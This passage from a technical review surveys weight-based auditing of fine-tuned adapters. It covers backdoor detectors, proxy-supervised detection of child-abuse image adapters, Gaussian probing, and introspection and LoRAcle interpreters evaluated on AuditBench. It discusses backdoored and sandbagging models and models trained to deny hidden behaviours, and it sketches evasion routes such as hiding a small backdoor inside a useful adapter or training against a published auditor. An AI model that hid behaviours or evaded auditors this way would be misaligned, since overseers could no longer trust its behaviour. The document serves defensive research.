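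The training procedure also differed. PEFTGuard's average of 0.963, obtained with the contrastive loss and three averaged classifiers, is higher than Z-PEFT's 0.943. This weakens the case that spectral summaries generalise better than raw weights. It doesn't show that PEFTGuard is better, because the two teams may have used different test adapters, and Sun and colleagues may have tuned their procedure to the left-out attacks. The evidence that Z-PEFT needs less compute is much clearer.

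The comparison is least fair to the five-statistic detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues designed it for adapters that change only four attention projections in layer 21. The news adapters in PADBench change two projections in all 32 layers, so the detector measures only a small part of each update. Pitzalis and colleagues also describe the detector's February version, which combines the projections, not the April one.

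Its results also can't tell us much about unseen attacks, because it did badly even on attacks it was trained on. Trained and tested on the same attack, it had an AUROC of 0.452 for RIPPLES, 0.413 for Syntactic and 0.640 for StyleBkd. Five statistics from one layer are evidently not enough for these adapters. Spectral statistics can still work on them, since Z-PEFT succeeds with much the same ones computed for every layer and head. A useful further test would be to compute the five statistics for whole projections in every layer, which would show how much of Z-PEFT's success comes from looking at heads separately.

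Pitzalis and colleagues set the cut-off for their reported accuracies using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set. If 50 of 100 adapters are backdoored, they flag the 50 with the highest scores. They acknowledge that this measures how well the scores separate the two groups, not how accurate the detector would be in use. Someone screening uploads doesn't know how many are backdoored and has to choose the cut-off in advance. That choice can matter a lot. In PEFTGuard's results with a single training attack, a detector with an AUROC of 0.849 was no more accurate than a coin toss.

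## Detecting harmful subject matter in image adapters

The detectors described so far look for behaviour hidden behind a trigger. An image adapter made to produce child sexual abuse material doesn't need a trigger, and any deception is in the uploader's description. A moderator therefore wants to know what kind of images the adapter was trained on.

Hardly anyone can lawfully hold the harmful adapters needed to train a classifier in the usual way, on labelled harmful and harmless examples. In the UK, possessing an AI model that can create child sexual abuse material was due to become an offence on 29 June 2026, according to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Africa and colleagues, whose study appeared in July 2026, trained their detector on a lawful property, apparent age, an approach they call proxy supervision. They did not train any harmful adapters or generate any harmful images.

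### Why the strongest output direction should show the subject

Most of the tests use Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, where each part of the picture draws information from the words. In these layers, the value projection turns each word's encoding into the information that reaches the picture.

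An adapter for a single subject has to recognise a cue in the prompt and then add the subject to the picture. In the ideal case from the first section, the update is $\Delta W = \gamma w a^{\top}$, with $a$ for the cue and $w$ for the added direction. Scaling both vectors to length 1 gives

$$\Delta W = \big(\gamma \lVert w\rVert \lVert a\rVert\big)\, \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert} \left(\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert}\right)^{\top}.$$

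For positive $\gamma$ this is a singular value decomposition, so the leading left singular direction $u_1$ is $w/\lVert w\rVert$. Making the adapter stronger changes $\gamma$, and picking another trigger word changes $a$, but $u_1$ still points along $w$.

The way LoRA training starts gives another reason to prefer the output side. With $B$ at zero and $A$ at its random starting value $A_0$, a gradient of $wa^{\top}$ for the full matrix makes the first training step, with step size $\eta$, produce the update

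$$B_1A_0 = -\eta\, w\,(A_0^{\top}A_0\,a)^{\top}.$$

The output direction $u_1$ is exactly $w$, but the random matrix scrambles the cue in the leading input direction $v_1$. Two adapters that learn the same subject from different random starts should therefore agree more on $u_1$ than on $v_1$. This fits the results of Africa and colleagues, who sorted adapters by subject with an average AUROC of 0.979 using the output directions and 0.822 using the input directions.

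A real update also contains other things the adapter learned in training. These additions leave $u_1$ nearly unchanged as long as they are small compared with the gap between the first two singular values. If those values are 5 and 3, a disturbance whose largest singular value is 0.2 can turn $u_1$ by at most about 6 degrees. If they are 5 and 4.9, the same disturbance can make the second singular value overtake the first, which turns $u_1$ by 90 degrees. The method therefore needs one direction to be clearly dominant, and an adapter that learned two subjects about equally well may not have one.

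To build the detector, Africa and colleagues take $u_1$ from each of the 16 cross-attention value projections in Stable Diffusion 1.5, give the vectors consistent signs and join them into one list of 12,480 numbers. A simple classifier, usually logistic regression, then uses this list to detect harmful subject matter. Each base model needs its own detector because layer shapes differ between models.

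### What 957 harmless adapters show

The main benchmark has 957 adapters, each trained on one concept from a public image dataset. The rank, learning rate and optimiser (the rule that updates the weights in training) vary at random. For each category, the AUROC measures how well the detector separates adapters in that category from all the others.

| Category | Adapters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, grouped by age | 300 | 0.998 |
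| Animal genera | 300 | 0.984 |
| Objects | 100 | 0.989 |
| Scenes | 100 | 0.963 |
| Birds | 100 | 0.945 |
| Textures | 47 | 0.951 |
| Land cover | 10 | 1.000 |

The average was 0.976, and it fell to 0.50 when the labels were shuffled. Detectors for two newer image models, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, averaged 0.997 and 1.000. Choosing one of seven categories is harder than ranking, and the detector's accuracy on that task, averaged over the categories, was 76%. Most of its mistakes were among the natural-image categories.

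A weakness of these scores is that each category comes from its own dataset, so the detector could be recognising the dataset's typical resolution or framing instead of the subject. Pictures from CUB, for example, count as "birds", while woodpeckers from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, count as "animal genera".

Africa and colleagues used this overlap to test whether $u_1$ encodes the subject or the dataset. They trained a detector to tell birds from everything else, using birds from only one source, and tested it on birds from the other. The AUROC was 0.77 when they trained on CUB birds and 0.85 when they trained on iNaturalist birds, compared with 0.957 when the training data included both. They conclude that $u_1$ encodes the subject. The drop suggests that it encodes both, although some of the drop could come from the iNaturalist birds all belonging to one genus. Dependence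 on the dataset matters to moderators because harmful adapters will have been trained on pictures that are in no public dataset.

### Telling age from the weights

The age test avoids the problem of different sources because all 300 adapters were trained on AI-Face, a dataset of synthetic faces. The adapters differ in whether the faces they were trained on look like children, youths or adults. The average AUROC for the three groups was 0.993.

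Africa and colleagues also tested the detector on 270 more adapters, trained on mixtures of adult and child faces with 10% to 90% children. The detector had never been trained on mixtures, but the probability it gave to "child" rose steadily with the share of children and passed 0.5 when that share was about 55%.

Most uploads to a repository have nothing to do with age, so the detector should give no confident answer about them. On 627 adapters for subjects such as birds, scenes and objects, the highest probability it assigned to any class averaged 0.367, close to the 0.333 it would assign if all classes were equally likely. It never exceeded 0.7, the threshold for a confident answer, though with a sample this size the true rate of confident answers could still be as high as about 0.5%. A detector trained on SDXL adapters also made no confident mistakes on 627 unrelated adapters.

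A further test used 100 adapters trained on people without age labels. Again the detector gave no confident answers, and the probability it assigned to its top class averaged 0.40. Africa and colleagues count this as a success because the detector doesn't react to faces alone. But people in pictures have an apparent age even without labels, so unless these adapters were trained on a mix of ages, a detector that recognises age in general should have confidently classified many of them as adult. It may have learned to recognise age only in portraits like those in AI-Face. If so, it would rarely raise false alarms, but it would also fail to flag harmful adapters trained on other pictures.

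Flagging adapters that differ from the rest, without using labels, is no substitute for training a detector on labelled examples. One such method detected textures with an AUROC of 0.96 and scenes with 0.92, but it scored 0.49 for age, which is no better than chance, so a detector needs labelled examples to identify adapters by age.

### Direction, strength and training settings

To find out what carries the signal, Africa and colleagues kept the benchmark fixed and changed only the features.

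| Features from each matrix | Numbers per adapter | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading output directions | 37,440 | 0.985 |
| Leading output direction, $u_1$ | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values | 128 | 0.959 |
| Average of $\Delta W$ | 12,480 | 0.872 |
| Frobenius norm | 1 per matrix, 16 in all | 0.850 |

$u_1$ scores slightly higher here than in the main test because the adapters were split differently. The direction does best, but the singular values do surprisingly well with about a hundredth as many numbers. Without the directions, they don't encode what the pictures show, such as a bird. Perhaps some kinds of pictures are harder to learn or more varied, and so leave larger or more spread-out updates.

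A stronger argument for $u_1$ is that it changes little when the weights are perturbed. Rescaling an adapter doesn't change $u_1$ at all, and storing the weights at lower precision made almost no difference to the age detector. Adding random noise as large as the weights lowered the detector's AUROC only from 0.992 to 0.985. The condition on the gap helps explain this. Random noise spreads over hundreds of directions, so for matrices of this shape its largest singular value is less than a tenth of its Frobenius norm. The study also found two evasion techniques that worked moderately well, but withholds the details.

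A detector might also respond to how someone trained an adapter rather than what it learned. As a control, Africa and colleagues tried to predict the training settings from $u_1$. The AUROCs were 0.51 for rank, 0.55 for learning rate and 0.43 for the optimiser, all close to chance. Replacing the captions with random ones didn't lower the detector's AUROC, which was 1.00 with random captions and 0.99 with real ones. These are good controls for the settings they cover, but training runs can differ in other ways.

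Two earlier studies show why such controls matter. In *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024) trained 30 adapters for each of 140 artists on that artist's paintings. They flattened each adapter's raw factors and used principal component analysis to reduce them to about 150 numbers. A standard clustering method then grouped unseen adapters by artist with a score of 0.965, where 0 is random grouping and 1 is perfect. The best method working from the original paintings scored 0.890. But every adapter had rank 16 and the same training configuration. When new adapters were trained on three paintings each instead of 15, their coordinates shifted from the old ones and needed a correction. Africa and colleagues ran the same method on their own rank-16 adapters, which had varied learning rates and optimisers, and got an AUROC of only 0.673.

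Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, released 100,000 rank-1 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on ten broad classes such as dogs, cars and fruit. With 50,000 of them, a network given the flattened weights identified the right class 93% of the time. With 1,000, it was right only 16% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Using a single well-chosen matrix from each of those same 1,000 adapters gave up to 97% accuracy. The best matrices were in cross-attention, while most self-attention matrices, which connect parts of the picture with each other, gave accuracy near chance.

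Liu and colleagues found, contrary to Duszenko and Bielak, that cross-attention was the worst place to look for artistic style, with a clustering score of 0.673, compared with 0.948 for self-attention. Differences in the captions could explain the disagreement. Duszenko and Bielak put the class name in every training prompt, so their cross-attention matrices may reflect the word "dog" as much as the pictures of dogs. Liu and colleagues used captions with a random identifier for each adapter and no style words, which they suggest left cross-attention with nothing consistent to learn. Uploaders choose the captions, so a detector that depends on them is easy to mislead. The test with random captions is therefore one of the more reassuring results for $u_1$.

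Duszenko and Bielak also tested detection of explicit content directly, with 160 adapters, and report 98% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the explicit adapters were trained on anime and manga drawings and the harmless ones on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the detector might have succeeded just by telling drawings from photographs. Duszenko and Bielak had only 32 adapters in the test split, and chose which matrix to use by how well it did in the evaluation.

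Input directions are less useful for sorting adapters, but they can be used to find out what an unlabelled adapter is for. The inputs to a cross-attention value projection are encoded words, so one can measure how well a prompt matches the leading input directions without generating an image. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) search for prompts this way in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*. Their second stage generates images from the best candidates, so the full method cannot be used for abuse material.

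### Age hidden behind a trigger

An uploader could also hide harmful subject matter behind a trigger. Africa and colleagues built a harmless version of this. They trained 60 adapters to learn faces of a certain age only in connection with a rare trigger word, and included ordinary pictures so that the adapters would behave normally without it. They trained another 60 to learn age without a trigger.

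Among the open adapters, $u_1$ identified the age group perfectly. Among the triggered ones, the average AUROC was 0.83, with 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths, which implies about 0.85 for adults. The study mistakenly compares these figures with a "chance floor" of 0.33, which is the accuracy of random guessing among three groups. Chance for AUROC is 0.5. The result for children is still strong, but the result for youths is much weaker than it appears when compared with 0.33. If the 60 adapters were divided equally among the age groups, the result for youths is only about two standard errors above chance.

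The study seems to have trained and tested a separate classifier within each group of 60. If so, the 0.83 shows that the hidden age leaves a trace in the weights, but it doesn't show that a detector trained on open adapters would find that trace. A moderator would have only a detector trained on open adapters unless someone also trained triggered examples.

$u_1$ also separated the triggered adapters from the open ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. This may reflect a difference in training recipe rather than hidden content, because only the triggered adapters were trained on extra ordinary pictures, and these alone could change the strongest direction of an update. Many people use the same recipe innocently, to teach a model one particular face or object without changing how it draws faces or objects in general, and a detector that recognised the recipe would flag their adapters too.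 The controls for rank, learning rate and optimiser don't rule this out, because none of them concerns the extra pictures. A third group, trained with a trigger word and the same extra pictures but no hidden content, would help separate the two explanations.

A related test used no triggers and instead mixed face pictures into the training data of adapters for other subjects. When faces made up 5% to 10% of the pictures, $u_1$ separated these adapters from those without faces with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88, and at 50% it separated them perfectly. So a subject can be detectable even when it makes up a small share of the training data, although faces are probably an easy case because they are very different from the rest of the data.

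### Gaussian probing

The main alternative does run the model, but stops short of making a picture. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, worked with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on a method they call Gaussian probing. They load the adapter into its base model, start from random noise $\nu_j$ and carry out the usual denoising steps. At each step $t$ they record the activations $H^{(t)}$ in a chosen layer, and then they average over all $T$ steps and $m$ noise samples:

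$$\Phi = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\nu_j).$$

A linear classifier takes this average as input. Nobody has to write a prompt, and the average has the same length whatever the adapter's rank. The method takes much more compute than $u_1$, because 1,024 noise samples with 30 steps each require 30,720 passes through the network for each adapter. It also raises a legal question that $u_1$ does not, because denoising produces a compressed image even if nobody decodes it.

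Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that activations reveal content, while raw weights also reveal incidental facts about training. They tested this on about 1,000 SDXL adapters from CivitAI, a site for sharing image models. The adapters for adult content had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the others, and tended to have larger updates. A classifier using only the size of each layer's update did about as well as one using compressed raw weights. When they rescaled every layer to the same size, the AUROC of the raw-weight classifier fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. This is a reasonable concern about raw weights, but it doesn't apply to $u_1$, which ignores size. The age detector of Africa and colleagues scored 0.992 both before and after a similar rescaling.

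Another part of their argument is less convincing. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, and tested each classifier on adapters from datasets absent from its training. Classifiers on raw weights did better than probing on two of three base models. They attribute this to the weights encoding which dataset an adapter came from, because a classifier on raw weights could also tell apart two datasets of the same kind. But learning to recognise the training datasets shouldn't help a classifier with new ones, so the weights probably also carried information about content.

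Africa and colleagues compared the two methods on their own adapters:

| Test | $u_1$ | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Animal genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Combining $u_1$ with probing raised the seven-category AUROC to between 0.993 and 0.995. Accuracy improved more. On the adapters where both methods were available, $u_1$ was right 74% of the time and probing 82%, averaged over the categories, while the combinations reached 88% to 90%. The two methods therefore make different mistakes, and a moderator who can run both should do so. The comparison is somewhat unfair to probing, though, because the probes used activations from a single layer. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that combining several layers worked better.

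They also found that probes of the denoising network entirely missed adapters that change only the text encoder, the part of the model that turns the prompt into numbers. Adding probes of the text encoder raised the share of adult adapters found by 28 percentage points on Stable Diffusion 1.5. $u_1$ probably misses these adapters too, because it describes the cross-attention update and they have none. Africa and colleagues did not test their method on text encoders.

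Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested Gaussian probing on real harmful adapters, on which $u_1$ has not been tested. Authorised bodies held these adapters (18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev), and the researchers never possessed them. The harmless and adult adapters came from CivitAI. Across repeated training and test splits, probing identified all 126 harmful adapters. It wrongly flagged under 1% of the harmless adapters for the two older models and 4.2% for FLUX. It also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult adapters, some of which may have been trained on abuse material. A classifier using compressed raw weights had AUROCs of only 0.68 to 0.87, probably because it had very many features and very few examples.

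The samples are small, and finding 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 85%. A bigger worry is that the harmful adapters came from a different source than the rest. If a few people made most of them, or used unusual software, the classifier could have learned to recognise those makers or that software instead of the harmful subject matter. Outsiders can't check this because Suriyakumar and colleagues, for good reasons, did not disclose where the adapters came from. They present the result as evidence that the groups are separable in this data, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in practice.

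### From age to the harmful combination

Although $u_1$ can tell a child's face from an adult's, it may not be able to identify adapters for abuse material, which combine children with sexual content. Adapters for ordinary portraits of children are lawful and usually innocent, so a moderator who acted on age alone would flag people making family pictures. The moderator could also miss harmful adapters, because $u_1$ keeps only one direction from each matrix, and in a harmful adapter that direction might reflect the sexual content or the style of the pictures more than anyone's age. Nobody has checked whether that direction would resemble the ones learned from harmless portraits.

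Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their tests on harmless proxies don't guarantee detection of the harmful combination. They still describe the test with mixed adult and child faces as direct evidence for proxy supervision. That test shows that the detector's response changes gradually with the share of child faces. But all the mixtures consist of the same kind of harmless portrait, so none is closer to the harmful combination than the training data was.

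A better proxy would itself be a combination of concepts. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2026), which studies whether removing pictures of children from training data prevents misuse, uses a child wearing glasses, and the same proxy would work here. One could train an age detector and a glasses detector on separate sets of adapters, then test whether together they distinguish adapters trained on children with glasses from those trained on children without glasses or adults with them. The authorised bodies that hold real harmful adapters would still need to test whether the method extends from this lawful combination to the unlawful one. They could compute $u_1$ for the 126 adapters from the probing study on an ordinary processor, without running any of them.

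## Describing learned behaviour in words from weight changes

Several groups have trained language models to describe in ordinary sentences what another language model learned from fine-tuning. Detectors don't provide this kind of description. For example, a backdoor detector can't show what the backdoor does, and an age detector can't show that an image adapter learned one company's logo.

These methods follow two designs. In one, researchers attach a small adapter to the suspect model and ask the model what it has learned, which requires running it. In the other, a separate language model takes the weight update as input, so the suspect model never runs.

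### Asking the suspect model

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, attach an adapter to the suspect model. They first fine-tune many copies of one base model $M$, each to have a known behaviour. Copy $i$ has the update $\Delta_i$ and comes with a question $x_i$, such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and the true answer $y_i$, such as "Harry Potter". They then train one describing adapter $A$ for all the copies by minimising

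$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\oplus$ means adding an update to the weights. Only $A$ changes during this training. The question is the same for every copy but the answer is different, so $A$ can do well only if it gets the information in $\Delta_i$ into the model's answer.

In the main test, each copy mentions a particular topic, such as the NBA (the American basketball league), only when the prompt starts with a secret three-digit code, as in "Your SEP code is 432". Otherwise, it answers normally. Goel and colleagues trained the describing adapter on 4,660 such copies and tested it on 100 others with new topics. A language model graded the resulting descriptions from 1 to 5.

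With the describing adapter, the base model Qwen3-4B received an average grade of 4.76, although nobody entered the code. Without the adapter, the same question scored 1.21. A baseline in which another language model guessed the topic from replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. This baseline did about as well as the describing adapter only when the code came before every question. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, with a grade of 4.66 when the character was at the start of the prompt and 4.58 at a random position.

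When Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to report the trigger code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 codes right on any of five base models. This is no better than chance, since guessing at random among 1,000 possible codes would average 0.5 correct answers in those 500 attempts. They tentatively suggest that reporting the topic only requires setting off some version of the behaviour, while reporting the code requires working backwards from how the model recognises the code to the code itself. Similarly, a computer can check a password against a scrambled copy even though nobody could recover the password from that copy.

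Goel and colleagues' describing adapters wrote free text, but each could answer only the question it was trained on, much like a classifier. The team trained another adapter on models fine-tuned on invented news stories, and it learned to give the headline behind the stories, with an average grade of 4.22. It scored only 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on headlines.

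### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *Introspection Adapters*, with larger models and more varied training behaviours. Most of their experiments use Llama-3.3-70B. They made 682 training models in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play, odd habits and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Some of these models have a harmful behaviour mixed with harmless distractors. In others, the odd habit appears in only 6% to 15% of the training examples. The target answers are first-person descriptions, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".

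A second training stage is meant to discourage invented answers. The adapter generates several descriptions of a model with a known behaviour, and a language model scores each one from 1 to 10. Training then makes a description with a score of 7 or higher more likely than one that scored at least two points lower.

Model size had the largest effect. With the adapter, Qwen3 models correctly described new behaviours from the training categories 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% of the time at 14 billion. Without it, they were correct less than 10% of the time at every size.

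Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly brings out information the model could already use. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of their full rank-16 adapter in all layers, and adding one fixed vector to one layer's activations more than doubled the baseline. If they are right, this design is closer to prompting the model with a very good question than to reading its weights.

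Running the model has the advantage of also revealing behaviour in the base model. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours that their adapter had not been trained to report. The behaviours were described in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning had added them, and in 8% and 10% when they were in the base model from the start. A method that uses only the weight update would miss a backdoor in the base model, and so would the detectors in earlier sections.

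Shenoy and colleagues tested disguised attacks by fine-tuning nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally on plain text. They collected descriptions of each model and had a language model reduce them to the five most likely behaviours. On average, one of the five was correct in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models had at least one successful run. The descriptions included compliance with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher, so an owner would learn what was wrong but not how to reproduce it.

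### How LoRAcles puts weights into a language model

*LoRAcles* (2026), a paper on the second design, describes language models that take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them. In *Weight Oracles*, language models learn to read the raw weights of small transformers. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that these models simulated such transformers with up to 99% accuracy, with ordinary code doing part of the calculation. Writing out every weight is impractical for an adapter with millions of them, so *LoRAcles* uses singular directions instead.

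The directions enter through the residual stream, a vector at each position in the text that every transformer layer reads from and adds its output to. The query, key and value projections read from the residual stream, as do two of the three matrices in a modern feed-forward block. The attention output projection and the third feed-forward matrix write to it. Each of these seven matrices therefore has either its input or its output in the same space as the residual stream.

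The model card *LoRAcle*, for a version built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, gives the calculation. For matrices that read, it uses

$$A^{\top}(B^{\top}B)A = \Delta W^{\top}\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, v_i v_i^{\top},$$

and for matrices that write, it uses

$$B(AA^{\top})B^{\top} = \Delta W\Delta W^{\top} = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, u_i u_i^{\top}.$$

The eigenvectors of the first matrix are the input directions $v_i$, and those of the second are the output directions $u_i$. Both matrices have eigenvalues $\sigma_i^2$. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives $\sigma_i v_i$ or $\sigma_i u_i$, which the card calls a direction token. Direction tokens depend only on the product $BA$, so the choice of factors doesn't matter, as in W2T.

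This version keeps 16 directions for each matrix type in each layer. With 48 layers and seven types, an adapter becomes

$$16 \times 48 \times 7 = 5{,}376 \text{ vectors of } 2{,}048 \text{ numbers.}$$

Each feed-forward block in this base model has 128 parallel parts, called experts, each with its own update. The calculation sums $\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W$ over the experts (or $\Delta W\Delta W^{\top}$ for the output matrix), which is equivalent to stacking their updates into one large matrix. According to the card, averaging the updates first would weaken the signal about a hundredfold because updates from different experts cancel. For example, if two experts had updates $D$ and $-D$, the average update would be zero, but the sum of $\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W$ would be $2D^{\top}D$.

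The prompt contains 5,376 placeholders, one for each direction, followed by a question. When the language model processes the prompt, a program changes the residual stream at each placeholder after an early layer. If the vector there is $h$ and the direction token is $d$, the new vector is

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

The model then writes its answer as usual. It is the base model that the suspect adapter was made for, with a rank-256 interpreter adapter trained for this task. Sharing the base model should help, because a direction that represents whales in the suspect model probably represents something similar in the interpreter. However, each base model needs its own interpreter.

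These steps discard some information. Dividing by $\lVert d \rVert$ removes the singular value, so the interpreter gets the order of the directions but not their strengths. The published code has no sign rule like W2T's, so the same update could give a direction with either sign. The method also keeps only one side of each matrix, so it loses the link between an input direction and the output it produces, which for a backdoor is the link between trigger and payload. The interpreter might still recover this link from how directions in different layers fit together.

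### Making training data from documents

Goel et al. and Shenoy et al. had to invent behaviours and build a model for each one. LoRAcles avoids most of this work by starting from ordinary documents. Each training adapter learns from a small set of documents, and the questions are about what they contained. LoRAcles calls this self-supervised because the answers come from the documents.

The *LoRAcles* collection has about 27,600 training adapters, each made from 1 to 22 documents on subjects such as asthma, aquarium cleaning and celebrity gossip. The learning rate varies from 0.0003 to 0.001, and the number of passes through the documents from one to three, so that the interpreter doesn't overfit to a single training recipe. Some questions ask for a short phrase, a summary or a list of topics, and others for a specific fact, a yes or no, or as much detail as possible. A short answer might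 be "Infrastructure repair and construction projects". The language model Claude wrote the questions and answers for at least one version of the interpreter.

Performance rose steadily as the number of training adapters grew to 100,000, though the paper says the method may need refinement to go further. Documents scale better than hand-made behaviours, but an answer written from them can contain details that the adapter never learned. One question in the collection asks which paintings an artist would show at a gallery event, and the answer includes the date, the opening hours and the number of paintings. In the Qwen3-Coder version, each adapter was trained for only 16 steps, so its weights may not contain details like the opening hours, in which case the interpreter is being trained to make them up.

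The model card reports a check on whether the interpreter uses the weights at all. For each of 181 new adapters, the developers gave the interpreter the adapter's own directions, random vectors or a different adapter's directions. They then measured the interpreter's cross-entropy loss on the correct answer, where lower is better.

| Input to the interpreter | Loss | Typical probability of each correct token |
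|---|---|---|
| The adapter's own directions | 1.80 | 17% |
| Random vectors | 2.49 | 8% |
| Another adapter's directions | 2.68 | 7% |

The last column is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. Each correct token is about twice as probable with the right directions as with random vectors, so the interpreter gets information from the weights. But the loss measures how well the interpreter predicts the next word of a correct answer given the words before it. When the interpreter writes its own answer, it can go wrong in the first few words and continue from that mistake.

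### AuditBench

Most work on describing behaviour now uses AuditBench, a set of 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026. It covers 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation and covertly favouring Russia's interests. There are four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model to deny it.

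The post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* explains the four combinations. The models learned their behaviour from either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. The developers trained them to deny it using either conversations without any admission or KTO, a method that rewards denials and penalises admissions. All 56 models are LoRA fine-tunes, which makes them convenient for weight-based methods.

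In the standard test, a language model acting as investigator chats with the suspect model, can use one or more extra tools, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The investigation succeeds if any guess is right. Shenoy and colleagues report a 59% success rate with their introspection adapter, averaged over 16 investigations of each model. The next-best tool reached 53%. The best earlier tool that uses a model's internals reached 44%, so the next-best tool must have worked only with the model's outputs, and the adapter improved on careful questioning by six percentage points.

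They also report that the adapter correctly described 50 of the 56 models at least once. This is a lenient measure, because one correct answer among many wrong ones is enough.

LoRAcles claims the best results so far on AuditBench. The account ceselder, which publishes the project's models, gives figures for one of the project's Qwen3-14B interpreters in *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*. This interpreter is a variant and not necessarily the one behind the claim. The interpreter wrote six descriptions of each AuditBench model, and ceselder reports that 13.1% of the descriptions were correct. At least one of the six was correct for 27 of the 56 models (48.2%).

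Even these figures are probably too high. The developers chose this stage of training because it had the highest AuditBench score, and a separate run with the same number of directions found a correct description for only 35.7% of the models. According to the model card, wording the reference answers as looser paraphrases of the 14 behaviours raises the score by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

With only the strongest direction from each matrix, the interpreter found a correct description for 8.9% of the models. This rose to 28.6% with eight directions and 35.7% with 32. The strongest direction is therefore rarely enough to describe these behaviours, although it was enough to identify the subject of many image adapters.

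These results can't be compared with the 59% for introspection adapters, because that test used a larger base model, an investigator that chatted with the model, and ten guesses. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) of Google DeepMind provide a closer comparison in *WaXup*. They trained introspection adapters for Qwen3-14B and asked each AuditBench model 50 questions. The adapter quickly memorised its 520 training models, and its performance on AuditBench then declined slightly.

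Their remedy was to create extra training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones,

$$\tilde{\theta} = \lambda\theta_i + (1-\lambda)\theta_j, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

and to have a language model combine the two descriptions. Averages of models fine-tuned from the same base tend to behave like a mixture of the originals, so the combined description is roughly true. This raised the share of correct answers by 4.7 percentage points, or 31%, which implies an increase from about 15% to about 20%.

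Both designs therefore gave mostly wrong answers on this base model, and the results varied with how the AuditBench models were trained. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and learned to deny it through KTO, the improvement was only 0.36 points, from about 8%. Boëlle and colleagues note that the original introspection adapter was hardly better than no adapter on these models. These training methods taught the models to deny their behaviour under ordinary questioning, not to defeat an introspection adapter, but an attacker could train a model directly against a published adapter.

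### Subliminal learning and semantic triggers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from training data that seems unrelated to it. For example, training on number sequences written by a model with a preference for cats can give another model the same preference. The numbers don't mention cats, so inspecting the training data doesn't reveal the preference. LoRAcles reports that its interpreters can detect subtle changes of this kind from the weights. This is a harder test than the document questions, where the training data is about the same thing as the answer.

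LoRAcles also claims to be the first tool with non-trivial performance at describing semantic triggers. A semantic trigger is a kind of request or subject, such as a question about classical music, while the codes that Goel and colleagues failed to recover are arbitrary strings. The two results are compatible, since a subject probably corresponds to a direction that the base model already uses, and the interpreter may therefore be able to describe it, while a code of three random digits has no meaning to describe.

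| Method | Does the suspect model run? | Is the trigger needed to find the behaviour? | Can the trigger stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, none of the codes was recovered |
| Shenoy and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, the descriptions never mentioned the cipher |
| *LoRAcles* | No, only the interpreter | No | Yes, though it can describe some semantic triggers |

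### Confident false descriptions

Introspection adapters often describe behaviours that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues report a high false positive rate, especially on the unmodified base model, where many of the behaviours the adapter described came from its training set. The choice of training models can also change the answers substantially. When the training set included harmless role-play, the share of correct answers about one group of AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that the many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to describe harmful behaviour.

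LoRAcles is also prone to hallucinations, according to its abstract. The card for the Qwen3-Coder version gives a typical example, in which the interpreter gets an event right but attaches the wrong name to it. The loss figures point to the same weakness, since another adapter's directions gave worse predictions than random vectors, which means the interpreter follows whatever the directions suggest. If it misreads them, it produces a fluent and specific description of something that never happened.

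A true description can also be incomplete. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model with 52 related habits, all of which exploit flaws in the automatic scoring system used to train it. Over 100 questions, the model described 16 of these habits with their adapter and two without it, but it never described the aim that connects them. LoRAcles currently describes only the most prominent changes. An attacker could exploit this by adding a small backdoor to an adapter that mainly teaches a useful task, such as giving medical advice or programming in Python. The description would then correctly report the useful task but omit the backdoor.

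### Checking a description or calibrating a score

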